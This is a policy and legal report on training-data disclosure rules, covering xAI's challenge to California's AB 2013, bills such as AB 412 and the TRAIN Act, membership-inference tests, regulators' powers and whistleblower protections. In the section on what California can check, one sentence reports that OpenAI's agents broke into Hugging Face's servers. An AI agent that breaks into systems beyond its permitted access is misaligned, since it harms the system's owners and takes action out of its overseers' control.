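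xAI has a better argument about how broadly AB 2013 applies. In *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025), the Ninth Circuit upheld an Oregon law on drug prices under which the state decides case by case whether the public interest justifies revealing a trade secret. AB 2013 has no such step. xAI (2026) also filed a brief with the Supreme Court criticizing a Ninth Circuit ruling against the drug industry, apparently the same one, because it feared the effect on its own datasets.

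### Is a list of data sources a trade secret?

xAI says its trade secrets include the sources and sizes of its datasets and its methods for cleaning them. The company has a good case that it takes reasonable steps to protect them. Its staff sign confidentiality terms, and each employee can use only the datasets they need, sometimes for a limited time.

It is less clear that all of this information is valuable because it is secret. Many developers use Common Crawl, the free archive of web pages, so a rival would learn little from knowing that xAI does too. But the identity of a small supplier of specialized medical data could be a trade secret. Even a list of public sources might qualify if the combination is unusual. xAI gives the example of a developer that trains a legal model on court websites and less obvious public ones.

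Much of what AB 2013 requires is less sensitive than suppliers' names. xAI objects to the items on copyright and personal information only if they require more than a yes-or-no answer. California could therefore keep much of the law even if a court protected some suppliers' names.

xAI's main problem so far is that it has not identified any particular secret. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes Bernal's criticism of its "generalizations and hypotheticals". xAI had acknowledged that many AI companies' datasets overlap. According to PPC Land, it never claimed that its own datasets were unique or unusually large, or that its cleaning methods were distinctive. The Ninth Circuit requires a company to describe its secrets precisely enough to separate them from general knowledge in the field.

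A company may have to reveal a secret to a court in order to protect it, but the court can keep the details out of the public record. xAI cites court orders that protect AI training data in other lawsuits. It could therefore identify a few valuable sources in a sealed filing and explain what a competitor would gain from each. This makes Bernal's ruling on trade secrets easier for xAI to overcome later than it might appear.

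xAI has meanwhile published a summary for Grok 4.5 under the EU's AI Act. The appeals court will normally consider only the evidence that Bernal had, but California could use the summary at trial, since a company cannot claim as secret what it has already published. This would not settle the question of suppliers' names, because the EU template lets developers leave most of them out.

### Secret recipe or ingredient label?

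xAI compares its datasets to the trade secrets behind fertilizers, airplane parts and drinks. On this view, AB 2013 is like a law that makes a soft-drink company publish its recipe. The comparison is fair to the extent that choosing good ingredients takes skill and money. But a recipe also includes quantities and instructions, and AB 2013 does not ask how much of each source a developer used or how it trained the model. A rival would still need the chips, the engineers and the data itself.

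*Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), a page by the nonprofit Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), objects that xAI is claiming other people's personal data and copyrighted works as its own secrets. This overstates xAI's claim, which is about which data it chose and how it prepared it. That information can be a trade secret even if xAI doesn't own the data.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology calls AB 2013 the "functional equivalent of an ingredient label". The comparison captures the law's purpose, but AB 2013 requires developers to disclose the sources or owners of datasets, and a food label does not usually name the farms that supplied the ingredients. A food label is also easier to use, because someone with a peanut allergy knows to avoid a food that lists peanuts, while few people would know what to do after reading that a model was trained on web pages.

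Ingredient lists can also be trade secrets. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court in Boston struck down a Massachusetts law that could have made public the ingredients of each brand of cigarette. The law required companies to list ingredients by weight, and publishing those lists would have made their products easier to copy. AB 2013 is less intrusive because it does not require proportions. But the case shows that calling something an ingredient list does not settle whether a state can constitutionally require its disclosure, even when the product is deadly and the public has an obvious interest in its contents.

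### Is AB 2013 too vague?

Constitutional due process requires laws to give people fair notice of what they must do, and courts apply this requirement more strictly when a law affects speech. xAI complained that the law does not define "dataset", but Bernal was not persuaded because the company used the word easily itself. xAI also says that a developer cannot tell whether a "high-level summary" should be 100 words or 100 pages, and that because the law's list of twelve items is not exhaustive, a developer could address them all and still not have done enough.

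Bernal replied that even if "high-level summary" is unclear by itself, a precise list follows it. He thought an incomplete list was probably acceptable because Ninth Circuit precedent allows some laws that list no factors.

Bernal left another of xAI's questions open. AB 2013 requires developers to document the data used to "train" a system, but their summary must cover datasets used in its "development". xAI says developers consider many more datasets during development than they use for training. If that is right, a developer might have to describe data that it collected and then rejected. Bernal wanted evidence about what the legislature meant and how the industry uses the two words.

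AB 2013 is unclear about how much detail it requires, but that may not make it unconstitutional. A developer can tell that it has to address each item, and the attorney general could clarify the rest by publishing an example of an acceptable summary. xAI's vagueness claim is also in tension with its trade-secret claim, because the less certain the law's requirements are, the harder it is for xAI to show that they will force it to reveal secrets.

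### The friend-of-the-court briefs

Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology filed a friend-of-the-court brief supporting California, along with 28 scholars and civil-society groups. California won the first round under the *Central Hudson* test, but they want the Ninth Circuit to use the more lenient *Zauderer* test because the court's reasoning will affect other AI laws.

The Knight Institute also supports California. It wants courts to apply a relaxed test to laws that help the public get accurate information about products. Because the institute defends free speech, its support may help the state answer the claim that AB 2013 is censorship. The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, joined a brief for California and argues that disclosure could help reveal concentration in the AI market.

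AI researchers have also filed a brief supporting California, and CAIDP lists the Center for Investigative Reporting and a group of intellectual-property scholars among those that planned to file one. No brief supporting xAI is known, but CAIDP's list would not include one because CAIDP was recruiting supporters for California. The business groups that opposed AB 2013 in the legislature have an obvious interest in the result.

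California's own brief, quoted in MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026), calls the disclosures "classic commercial speech".

### What the appeal could change

The Ninth Circuit could decide the case narrowly, for example by agreeing that xAI described its secrets too vaguely. It could also tell Bernal to apply a different test. These are the main possibilities:

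| Ruling | Effect on AB 2013 | Effect on other AI transparency laws |
|---|---|---|
| California wins under *Zauderer* | Stays in force, and xAI's free-speech claim becomes very difficult | States can more easily require facts about AI products |
| California wins under *Central Hudson* | Stays in force, but the state may have to prove at trial that the summaries are useful | States need evidence that each disclosure helps someone |
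| xAI wins under strict scrutiny | California cannot enforce it against xAI during the lawsuit | Most duties to publish become vulnerable |
| xAI wins on trade secrets | California cannot make xAI reveal the protected information during the lawsuit | Laws that let companies remove trade secrets are safer |
| xAI wins on vagueness | California cannot enforce it against xAI until the requirements are clearer | Laws with precise definitions or a standard form are safer |

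A victory for xAI would probably protect only xAI at first, because in 2025 the Supreme Court limited injunctions that benefit people outside a lawsuit. Other developers could then cite the ruling in their own cases. The EU's duties would not change, so companies that sell models in the EU would still have to publish summaries of their training data.

AI safety laws could be easier to challenge on free-speech grounds than AB 2013. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, which involves judgment. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked a California law that required online services to report on the risks their products posed to children, partly because companies had to give opinions about harmful content. A developer could argue that an assessment of catastrophic risk is similar. SB 53 is less open to a trade-secret challenge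 than AB 2013 because it lets developers remove trade secrets from what they publish.

Requirements to report only to the government should also be easier to defend in court. Bernal read *Stolfi* to mean that courts treat them more leniently than duties to address the public. California's rule that developers report critical safety incidents to a state office could therefore survive even if a court blocked the duty to publish safety frameworks.

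On November 9, nine days before the xAI argument, the Ninth Circuit issued a split ruling on California's climate-disclosure laws. According to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*, the state can make companies report emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy, but the court temporarily blocked requirements to report indirect emissions and climate-related financial risks. The ruling is mildly encouraging for AB 2013, since a company's training data is more like its own emissions than a forecast of financial risk, but less encouraging for laws that require companies to assess AI risks.

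Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts about products and not to make companies adopt the government's view of a disputed issue. The advice also applies to Congress, where a House bill, the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, would direct the Federal Trade Commission to write disclosure rules for training data. California could reduce the risk to AB 2013 by letting developers withhold a supplier's name if they can show it is a trade secret. But it would need someone to check those claims, or developers could withhold every name that might interest a rights holder.

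## Should developers have to identify individual works?

No California, US federal or EU law requires a developer to tell a rights holder, outside a lawsuit, whether it trained a model on a particular work. Some proposals would require developers to publish a list of works, and others would require them to answer rights holders who ask. A few would have courts assume that a developer used a work unless it proves otherwise. Requiring answers on request looks the most workable, because the rights holder supplies the ownership details that developers say they cannot find. California's AB 412, which took this approach, passed the Assembly and two Senate committees before a third Senate committee shelved it in August 2026.

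*Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (Kochetkov, 2026) examines 40 laws, court rulings and policy documents from 2019 to 2026, mostly from the EU and the United States. None created a general duty for developers to acknowledge authors whose works they had used for training.

| Proposal | Sponsor | What rights holders would get | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
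| Generative AI Copyright Disclosure Act | Adam Schiff, then in the US House | A public database of developers' notices | Lapsed in January 2025 |
| Resolution on copyright and AI | European Parliament | An itemized list of works | Adopted in March 2026, not binding |
| TRUMP AMERICA AI Act | Senator Marsha Blackburn | Published data records in an early version, a subpoena in a later one | Discussion draft |
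| AB 412 | Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, California Assembly | An answer within 30 days | Shelved in August 2026 |
| TRAIN Act | Senator Peter Welch; Representatives Madeleine Dean and Nathaniel Moran | A subpoena for training records | Introduced in both houses of Congress |
| French bill on presumed use | A group of senators | A presumption that the developer used the work | Introduced in December 2025, not known to be law |
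| Review of input transparency | UK government | Possibly best-practice guidance or a legal duty | Under way |
| Principles Code | Japanese government | A voluntary answer about a web address | Final since August 2026 |

### Lists open to everyone

Under Schiff's 2024 bill, developers would have sent the US Copyright Office a notice at least 30 days before releasing a generative AI system. The office would have put the notices in a public database, and a developer that failed to file would have owed at least $5,000. But the notice only had to include a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the copyrighted works used in training. The EU's AI Act uses the same phrase without requiring a list of individual works, so the American bill might not have required one either.

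The European Parliament's resolution is clearer, calling for a list that identifies each copyrighted work a developer used. The resolution has no legal force, though, and only the Commission can formally propose an EU law.

Senator Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, initially wanted developers to publish "Training Data Use Records" and "Inference Data Use Records", according to the National Law Review's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act* (2026). Inference means running a finished model, so the second kind would presumably cover material that a system uses while answering people. The requirement seems to have disappeared by March, since her office's *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a subpoena for rights holders but does not mention the records.

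Public lists would be easier to produce if they named web addresses instead of works, because nobody would have to work out who owns each work. LAION-5B is already a list of this kind, with the addresses and captions of more than five billion images. An illustrator can search it for her website, but that search would not find copies of her drawings that other people had posted elsewhere. A full list of addresses would also show competitors everything a developer had collected from the web.

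### A request under AB 412

AB 412 would have given rights holders membership access, meaning a yes-or-no answer about a particular work. Its last version, the California Legislature's *Generative artificial intelligence* (2025), covers works on record with the US Copyright Office and certain sound recordings from before 1972. The illustrator would therefore have to register her drawing before she could ask about it.

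She would then send a request through the developer's website, with proof of her identity, a signature and the registration number. The developer could ask for other information it reasonably needed, but not for a copy good enough to train on. Otherwise she might have to give the company a clean copy of her drawing to find out whether it already had one. She could instead send a fingerprint, a short code that a program calculates from the picture's distinctive features.

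The developer would have 30 days to search its datasets and records and tell her which of her works it found. The search would have to be able to detect cropped, resized and reformatted copies. She could ask about many works at once, but normally only once per quarter for each model.

Each day the developer was late would be a separate violation. She could sue for $1,000 per violation, or her actual losses if they were higher, plus legal fees. A developer that stayed silent for 100 days after the deadline could owe her $100,000.

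Opponents warned of "astronomical penalties", and Bauer-Kahan responded with an amendment that removed most of the risk. A rights holder would have to give 30 days' notice before suing, and the developer would owe nothing if it answered within that time. This may be too generous, because a company could ignore every request until it received a notice, and most artists would probably give up before sending one.

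AB 412 also gave developers a reason to name their sources by exempting models trained only on free public datasets that the developer had disclosed under AB 2013. A developer that used only LAION-5B could avoid individual requests by naming it, and the illustrator could then search the dataset herself. The exemption would not apply if the developer had also used pictures it crawled itself.

The Assembly passed the bill by 45 votes to 16 in May 2025. LegiScan's *Generative artificial intelligence* (2025) shows that on August 3, 2026, the Senate Appropriations Committee put it on the suspense file, a holding list for bills with costs to the state. On August 13, the committee decided to keep it there, so supporters would need to introduce a new bill in a later session.

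Federal copyright law might also block a new state bill, because it displaces state laws that create equivalent rights. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Generative artificial intelligence* (2026) concluded that AB 412 probably did not create such a right, because it neither banned training on copyrighted works nor required payment for it. The committee was less sure whether a court would find that the bill obstructed the purposes of federal law.

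### A subpoena under the TRAIN Act

The *Transparency and Responsibility for Artificial Intelligence Networks (TRAIN) Act*, a 2025 U.S. Senate bill, would let rights holders use the courts to find out whether a developer trained on their works, without first suing for infringement. This would avoid the question of whether developers should have to identify individual works.

An illustrator would ask the clerk of any federal district court for a subpoena, an order to produce records. She would swear that she believed in good faith that a developer had trained on her work, and that she would use the records only to protect her rights. If the paperwork was in order, the clerk would have to issue the subpoena. No judge would first consider whether her belief was reasonable, although a court could later penalize her if she had made the request in bad faith.

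The subpoena would require the developer to hand over copies of the copyright owner's works from its training data, or records that identified them with certainty. The developer would have to comply "expeditiously", but the bill sets no deadline in days. The owner could not share the material without permission. If the developer did not comply, the owner could ask a court to enforce the subpoena, and a court would presume that the developer had copied the owner's work unless the developer proved otherwise.

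This would be easier to use than AB 412 in one respect, because she could ask about an unregistered drawing. But she would have to go through a federal court instead of filling in a web form. The presumption would establish only that the developer had copied the drawing, and the developer could still argue that the copying was fair use.

Welch, a Vermont Democrat, introduced the Senate bill in July 2025 with Blackburn, Schiff and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican. The House version followed on January 22, 2026, according to Mondaq's *New House Bill on AI Transparency Aims to Pull Back the Curtain*. Both will lapse if the current Congress does not pass them.

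Giella (2026) reports in *How the next Congress will tackle AI copyright questions* that the TRAIN Act has support from both parties and from groups including the Authors Guild and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. The White House believes that training on copyrighted material is legal and wants Congress to leave the fair-use question to the courts. The TRAIN Act does so, since it only compels disclosure of what a developer used. Blackburn's March draft includes the same subpoena but also declares that unauthorized training is not fair use, which contradicts the White House's position. The subpoena probably has a better chance of passing as a separate bill.

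### Can a developer find one drawing among a billion?

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights nonprofit, called AB 412's demands impossible. In a June 1, 2026 letter, EFF (2026) pointed out that nobody can run a mass automated search of the Copyright Office's records. Photographers and newspapers can register many works as a group, with little information about each. A registered picture on the photo-sharing site Flickr may appear next to an unregistered one, and a story in a chat forum may not show who owns it. An owner can also register a work after the developer has finished searching.

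The Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *Generative artificial intelligence* (2026) records a similar argument from business groups, who said that no reliable machine-readable database of copyright holders exists and that registration records do not always identify the current owner.

These are strong objections to the version of AB 412 that EFF was writing about, which would have required developers to document every registered work they knew they had used and make reasonable efforts to identify the others and their owners. The objections apply even more strongly to the list the European Parliament wants, because authors in Europe generally do not register their works.

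But a week after EFF's letter, Bauer-Kahan agreed to remove the duty to catalog works. Under the later version, the illustrator would identify herself and her drawing, and the developer would only have to look for it.

Ben Zhao, a computer scientist at the University of Chicago who makes tools that protect artists' work from AI, told the committee that software for finding near-identical files is common. Storage companies such as Dell sell it, and Zhao published a paper on the subject as a student in 2003. The transcript, CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection* (2026), also records Bauer-Kahan describing an earlier demonstration in which a nonprofit searched public datasets for pictures of legislators and got instant answers. AI developers use similar methods to remove duplicates from their training data.

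Adam Eisgrau of the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, objected that a search cannot both identify a work precisely and tolerate changes to it. These goals do conflict. Suppose a program wrongly matches the fox drawing with one image in ten million. A search of a billion images would produce about 100 false matches, which an employee could check in a few minutes. But if each of the more than 23,000 people who backed the bill asked about one picture, the company would have about 2.3 million false matches to check. It could use a stricter setting to reduce that number, but would miss some altered copies. AB 412 would probably have allowed this within reason, since it required only a good-faith search.

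The business groups also argued that finding a file in a dataset does not prove that the developer trained on it, because developers filter, divide and convert their data first. A developer could reduce this problem by searching the filtered data just before converting it. A developer that had kept only the original collection could still tell the illustrator that it had collected her drawing but did not know whether it had trained the model on it, which is far more than she can learn now.

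EFF's warning about cost is more convincing. Large developers can afford search tools and staff to answer requests, but AB 412 had no exemption for small companies. Chudi Iregbulem, who runs a music app with a team of three, told the committee that the bill would make the team document every song its users played and find each song's owner. The amendments removed that duty, and an app that only recommends music may not count as generative AI. Still, a three-person company that had crawled the web to train an image generator would have needed a way to search what it had collected.

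A size threshold like those in SB 53 and the EU's template would solve this, but the illustrator would then get no answer from a small company whose model imitated her style. Legislators could instead give small developers more time to reply, or let them charge a modest fee.

EFF also doubts that rights holders need this information, because they have already filed more than 100 copyright lawsuits against AI companies. Bauer-Kahan replied that Taylor Swift could afford to sue to find out what a model was trained on, but the artists at the hearing could not. According to the Judiciary Committee's analysis, artists also need the information because two people can legally create similar pictures if neither copied the other. An artist whose work resembles a model's output therefore needs evidence that the developer had access to the original. The developer's confirmation that it used her work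 would provide that evidence, which could help her even if courts decide that training itself is fair use.

### What happens if the developer kept no records?

AB 412 would have required developers to search only the data and records they still had, and to keep the requests they received but not the training data. The amendments that made the bill workable also removed developers' duty to document works. The TRAIN Act has a similar weakness. A developer that truthfully said it had no records might count as having complied with the subpoena, in which case the presumption would not apply. Both bills could therefore reward a developer for deleting its data. American courts can punish a company for destroying evidence when it expects a lawsuit, but that would not affect a developer that deleted its data before it had reason to expect one.

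European proposals would shift the burden of proof to developers. Under the French senators' bill, a court would presume that an AI system had used a protected work if some sign made this plausible, such as output that closely resembled the work. The developer could then present evidence that it had not used the work. The European Parliament wants a similar presumption against developers that do not meet their transparency duties.

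Suppose the illustrator takes a developer to court and has enough evidence to trigger the presumption:

| What the developer did | Ordinary rule | Presumption of use |
|---|---|---|
| Used her drawing and kept records | She can prove it if the court orders the developer to produce them | She wins on this point |
| Used her drawing and kept no records | She probably cannot prove it | She wins on this point |
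| Did not use her drawing and kept records | She cannot prove it | The developer can show that she is wrong |
| Did not use her drawing and kept no records | She cannot prove it | She wins on this point, although she is wrong |

Under the ordinary rule, rights holders must prove that their works were used, so a developer's records can only hurt it. If courts instead presumed use, a developer without records would lose anyway, so keeping them could only help. Almost every developer would then have a reason to keep good records, because even the largest dataset omits many works and a developer cannot know in advance which rights holders will sue.

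However, to show that it had never used the drawing, a developer would have to keep a searchable copy or index of everything it trained on, possibly for years. This could conflict with a duty to delete people's personal data, and large companies would again find the expense easier to bear.

The presumption's reach would also depend on what courts accepted as a sign of use. If it was enough that the drawing had been on a public website, almost anyone with a website could invoke the presumption against almost any large developer, but few people could if the output had to resemble the drawing closely. Even where the presumption applied, the use might still be legal under the EU's exception for data mining. Supporters hope developers would buy licenses to avoid arguing over each work in court.

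### Voluntary answers in the United Kingdom and Japan

The British government has yet to decide whether developers should have a legal duty to disclose the works they train on. In 2025 the House of Lords voted repeatedly to add one to the bill that became the Data (Use and Access) Act. Beeban Kidron, a film director and member of the Lords, led the campaign. The House of Commons rejected each version, and the final act required ministers only to report on the subject.

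Their report, published in March 2026, found that the creative industries wanted more transparency, but people disagreed about what developers should disclose. The government then announced a review of how creators can control the use of their work online, including best practice on "input transparency", or what developers reveal about their training material. In *Protect creators' rights*, a petition with more than 10,000 signatures, Phelan asked for a legal duty to disclose copyrighted works in enough detail for creators to identify their own. In its reply on August 27, the government said it was still considering this and gave no date for a decision.

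Japan has gone further, but its approach is voluntary. Its Principles Code, which the government published in final form on August 25, asks AI companies to follow its principles or explain publicly why they do not. *AI's Black Box Has Entered the Chain of Title* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that a rights holder preparing legal action can give a company the web address where a work appeared and ask whether it trained on material from there. A user who finds an existing work similar to something they generated can ask a comparable question. The code also covers foreign companies that offer generative AI in Japan.

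Asking about a web address avoids most of the problems EFF raised. The illustrator would not need a registration number, and the company would not need to know who owned the drawing. The company could check its crawler's records for her website, though it might not know whether a dataset it got from someone else included the drawing.

The Japanese government planned to start accepting companies' notifications in autumn 2026 and to publish a list of the companies that submit them. Brinsa expects companies with clean data to be the most willing to take part and those with the most to hide to stay away. Business customers could put some pressure on those that stay away by asking why. Japanese copyright law generally permits AI training, so a candid answer about training data may carry little risk in Japan. But a rights holder could use it as evidence in an American lawsuit, which gives a global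 company a good reason to decline to answer and explain why.

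## Who can check that a training-data disclosure is true?

Nobody outside an AI company can reliably check a training-data summary by examining the finished model. Tests can sometimes show that a developer trained on a large collection of texts, but they rarely identify a single work, and they cannot find a source that nobody thought to test for. The company itself holds better evidence. EU regulators can demand it, copyright lawsuits have revealed some of it, and employees can identify what a summary omits. California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report such an omission to the state, but the newer protections in SB 53 usually do not cover these reports.

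### What a finished model can show

A match between a model's output and a published work is weaker evidence that the developer trained on that work than it seems. The matching passage may have come from any of several copies. Shen and colleagues add that a model can also combine fragments of other text to produce, word for word, a passage that its training data never contained. A model may also have been trained on a work without ever reproducing it, so the lack of a match does not show that the work was left out.

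Developers also train models not to repeat their training data. Meta did this with its Llama models, according to the US Copyright Office's *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, a summary of the authors' lawsuit over Books3 and other pirated collections. This protects authors by preventing people from getting a free copy of a book from the model, but it also removes evidence that the developer used the book.

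Omissions are harder to detect than false entries. If a developer names ten datasets, a researcher with copies of them can test whether the model seems to have learned from each. If the developer left out an eleventh, the researcher has to guess what it was. Omission is also more likely, since a company has an obvious reason to hide a pirated library and little reason to claim data it never used.

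### Testing for one text, or for many

The main technique for outsiders is membership inference. A language model assigns a probability to every fragment of text, and it tends to assign a slightly higher one to text it trained on. But some texts are easier to predict than others, so a tester does best to compare the probability with that from a reference model, a similar model that did not train on the text.

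Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) tested this under unusually good conditions in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They used OLMo 2, a model whose developer publishes its data and training recipe. They repeated a late stage of its training and added one document from each of 7,814 matched pairs, choosing which one by coin flip. The developer's own version of the model was a nearly perfect reference because it had trained on the same data without the added documents.

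When the test compared a document that appeared once in the model's training data with one that did not appear, it scored the trained-on document higher about 77% of the time. That is better than chance, but a poor basis for accusing anyone. The table shows how many of the inserted documents the researchers could identify while wrongly flagging 1% of the others.

| Test | Inserted documents identified |
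|---|---|
| No reference model, document seen once | 1.6% at most |
| Nearly perfect reference, document seen once | 3.8% |
| The same, with a correction for noise in each document | 8.8% |
| Nearly perfect reference, scientific paper seen four times | 41% |
| Nearly perfect reference, scientific paper seen eight times | 79% |

Suppose 200 of 100,000 documents were in the training data. With a test that detects 3.8% of training documents, a researcher would correctly flag about eight of the 200 and wrongly flag about 1,000 others. An outsider testing a commercial chatbot would probably do worse, because nobody outside the company has a nearly identical reference model, and the company doesn't have to reveal the probabilities that the test requires.

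The results for repeated documents suggest that widely copied works are easier to detect, but they are based on only about 100 pairs at each level. Developers usually remove duplicates, which would weaken this advantage.

Collections are much easier to test than single works, so a newspaper with thousands of articles has a better chance of detecting that a model was trained on its work than a poet with one poem. With the nearly perfect reference, the researchers needed 13 matched pairs to detect training on a collection 80% of the time. They needed 87 pairs when the reference was an earlier published version of the model.

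But the newspaper would also need comparable articles that the developer had definitely not used. Training on some scientific papers makes a model better at predicting all scientific papers. When Banaei and colleagues compared 13 papers the model had never seen with posts from a question-and-answer website, the test falsely indicated that the model had trained on the papers in more than 99.9% of trials. A publisher could easily make the same mistake of comparing different kinds of text, and a court would need an expert to notice it.

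The study covered one small text model, and single works may be even harder to detect in larger models. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that each text leaves a weaker trace when a bigger model makes fewer passes over more data. *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025) found that existing tests did no better than guessing on pre-training data under rigorous conditions, but worked much better on fine-tuned models. A hospital might therefore be able to show that a small company fine-tuned a model on the hospital's records, even though an author could not show that a large developer trained on a single novel.

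### What happened when nobody checked food labels

Supporters of AB 2013 compare its summaries to food labels, but Shen and colleagues treat that comparison as a warning. When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sampled products at random in 1994, it found that 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content. The FDA and the Department of Agriculture later stopped checking labels by random sampling. From 1998 to 2008, the FDA won only two court injunctions over misleading labels.

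Vitamins A and C break down in storage, so some of the errors may have been honest. The lack of enforcement is more worrying, because the government knew that many labels were wrong and stopped checking them.

Private lawsuits did not make up for this. Federal law gives consumers no right to sue over a false label, although competitors can sue over misleading claims. Shen and colleagues cite the juice maker POM Wonderful's case against Coca-Cola as a success, but POM's 2014 Supreme Court victory only let the case go ahead, and a jury found for Coca-Cola in 2016.

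Food labels are also much easier to check than training-data disclosures. A laboratory can buy a carton of juice and measure its vitamin C, but access to a chatbot does not let it measure what share of the training data came from pirated books. Food agencies employ many scientists, while Shen and colleagues say that government agencies have few, if any, AI experts.

### What regulators can demand

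The European Commission's AI Office has the strongest powers. Under *Article 91* of the AI Act, the Commission can demand a provider's documentation and any other information it needs to judge whether the provider complies. It can fine a provider for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. If the answers are insufficient, *Article 92* lets the office evaluate the model, with access to source code and help from independent experts.

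A company's records would be more useful than its model for checking a training-data summary. A reviewer could use a crawler's logs to check whether a list of top websites is accurate, but might learn from the source code only how the company processed the pages.

Recital 108, an introductory passage of the EU AI Act, calls for the AI Office to monitor developers without "a work-by-work assessment" of copyright compliance. This seems to rule out searching the data for infringements, but probably leaves the office free to compare a summary with the company's own logs. The European Commission also says it prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues" and keep its formal powers in reserve.

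Staffing also limits how much the EU AI Office can check. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

California has fewer ways to check a disclosure. AB 2013 does not provide for audits. The attorney general can subpoena a company's records, as he did after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. But he would need some reason to suspect a particular summary, and one that describes the data only as "publicly available data" gives him very little reason.

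### What copyright lawsuits brought out

Lawsuits have produced the most detailed public evidence so far. In a case that authors brought against Anthropic, the *Order on Fair Use* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) traces the company's book collection source by source. One of Anthropic's founders downloaded Books3, with 196,640 pirated books, in early 2021. The company then took at least five million copies from a second pirate library and two million from a third. It later bought and scanned millions of printed books, and trained different models on different selections from all these sources.

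The order lists copies of individual works, including five pirated copies of Andrea Bartz's novel *The Herd*, a level of detail that no disclosure law gives authors.

Even a judge had trouble getting complete information about Anthropic's training data. The company gave the authors suing it a spreadsheet showing what went into the data for various models, then took it back in April 2025, and the two sides were still arguing over it when the judge ruled that June. Anthropic also said it could not count all the copies it had made. The judge held the gaps in the record against the company but still ruled in its favor on the question of training.

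The authors suing Meta started from a research paper that named Books3, and the lawsuit led them to LibGen, a much larger pirated collection. According to Bloomberg Law's *Zuckerberg Approved AI Training on Pirated Books, Filings Say* (2025), they alleged that Meta's chief executive had approved the use of LibGen. They also said a Meta employee had admitted removing copyright information from the files to "conceal widespread copyright infringement". This is the authors' account of the evidence, and the judge later ruled for Meta on fair use.

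Copyright suits can check a disclosure thoroughly, but their scope is narrow. Plaintiffs must be able to afford years of litigation, and they usually start with a clue about what the company used. Much of the evidence stays under seal, and a settlement can end the case before more becomes public. Plaintiffs in these suits also have little reason to examine the pay of data workers or the use of medical records. If courts keep ruling that training is fair use, fewer authors may sue, and the public would lose its best source of information about training data.

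### What insiders know

An employee who prepared the training data can identify what a summary leaves out. Suchir Balaji, for example, helped gather and organize internet data for OpenAI's models during nearly four years at the company. He left in August 2024, and that October he told The New York Times that OpenAI had violated copyright law by training on protected material without permission. He also published an essay arguing that ChatGPT's training probably did not qualify as fair use, partly because its answers could compete with the sources it was trained on.

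OpenAI replied that it used publicly available data in ways that fair use protects. In November 2024 the newspaper, which was suing OpenAI, named Balaji in a court filing as someone who might have relevant documents. He died later that month and never testified.

Balaji's public allegations were mainly about whether the training was legal. He did not publish a list of secret datasets, and AB 2013 was not yet in force, so he was not accusing OpenAI of a false disclosure. But someone with his job could have compared a published summary with the training data.

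At a company like xAI, which restricts each employee's access to datasets, few employees could tell whether a training-data summary was complete.

### An employee finds a source missing

Suppose a data engineer at a large frontier developer in San Francisco reads the company's AB 2013 summary, which lists public web pages and licensed news archives as the sources of the training text. The engineer knows that a fifth of the text came from books the company bought and scanned. The company may not have infringed copyright, because the judge in the Anthropic case found such scanning and training to be fair use. The engineer reports the omission to a manager and then to California's attorney general, and the company fires the engineer.

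The table shows whether each law would protect the report, and whether the answer would change if the books were pirated.

| Law | Bought and scanned books | Pirated books |
|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code 1102.5 | Yes, as a suspected violation of AB 2013 | Yes |
| SB 53's covered-employee provisions | No | No |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | No, because the engineer's contract is Californian | No, for the same reason |
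| Proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Only if the engineer also suspects a federal violation | Yes, because copyright infringement violates federal law |

Section 1102.5 requires only that the employee have reasonable cause to believe the company broke the law. AB 2013 tells developers to disclose the sources or owners of their datasets, and leaving out a fifth of the text looks like a clear failure to do so. The company could cite California's argument in the xAI appeal that the law calls only for high-level descriptions. That defense would be weak here, but stronger if the summary had said "publicly available and other data". A vague summary therefore protects a company, because outsiders cannot disprove it and employees have less reason to call it false.

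SB 53 does not help the engineer because its ban on misleading statements covers only those about catastrophic risk. LawAI's reading of the act suggests that the engineer could report such a statement if the missing source were a set of papers on making pathogens and the company had publicly claimed to have removed such material for safety reasons.

The EU template covers scanned material, so the Directive would protect a colleague in Dublin with an Irish contract who reported that the same books were missing from the company's EU summary for a new model.

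Gitau and colleagues list AB 2013 among the state laws that the proposed federal Act does not cover. To be protected under the Act, the engineer would therefore have to argue that a false summary violates federal consumer law by deceiving customers. That argument would matter most to a contractor doing the same job, because section 1102.5 does not cover contractors.

A report like this could also improve the other checks, and the engineer would only have to say what to look for, without handing over the dataset. Once the attorney general knew about the books, he could ask for the purchase records instead of asking generally what the company had used. Researchers could test the model on a few dozen of the titles if they had suitable books for comparison.

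### Would a true summary be enough?

Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, argues that even a detailed and accurate summary of a dataset's contents would omit what matters most: why the developer chose the dataset and how anyone could contest the choice. The public does not know, for example, how the largest developers' crawlers decide which pages to collect first. Research on other crawlers suggests that such decisions can favor older, well-connected, English-language institutions.

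Orr also argues that documentation written afterwards makes an improvised process look orderly. This argument draws partly on *The social construction of datasets* (Orr and Crawford, 2024), which interviewed dataset creators and found their work messy.

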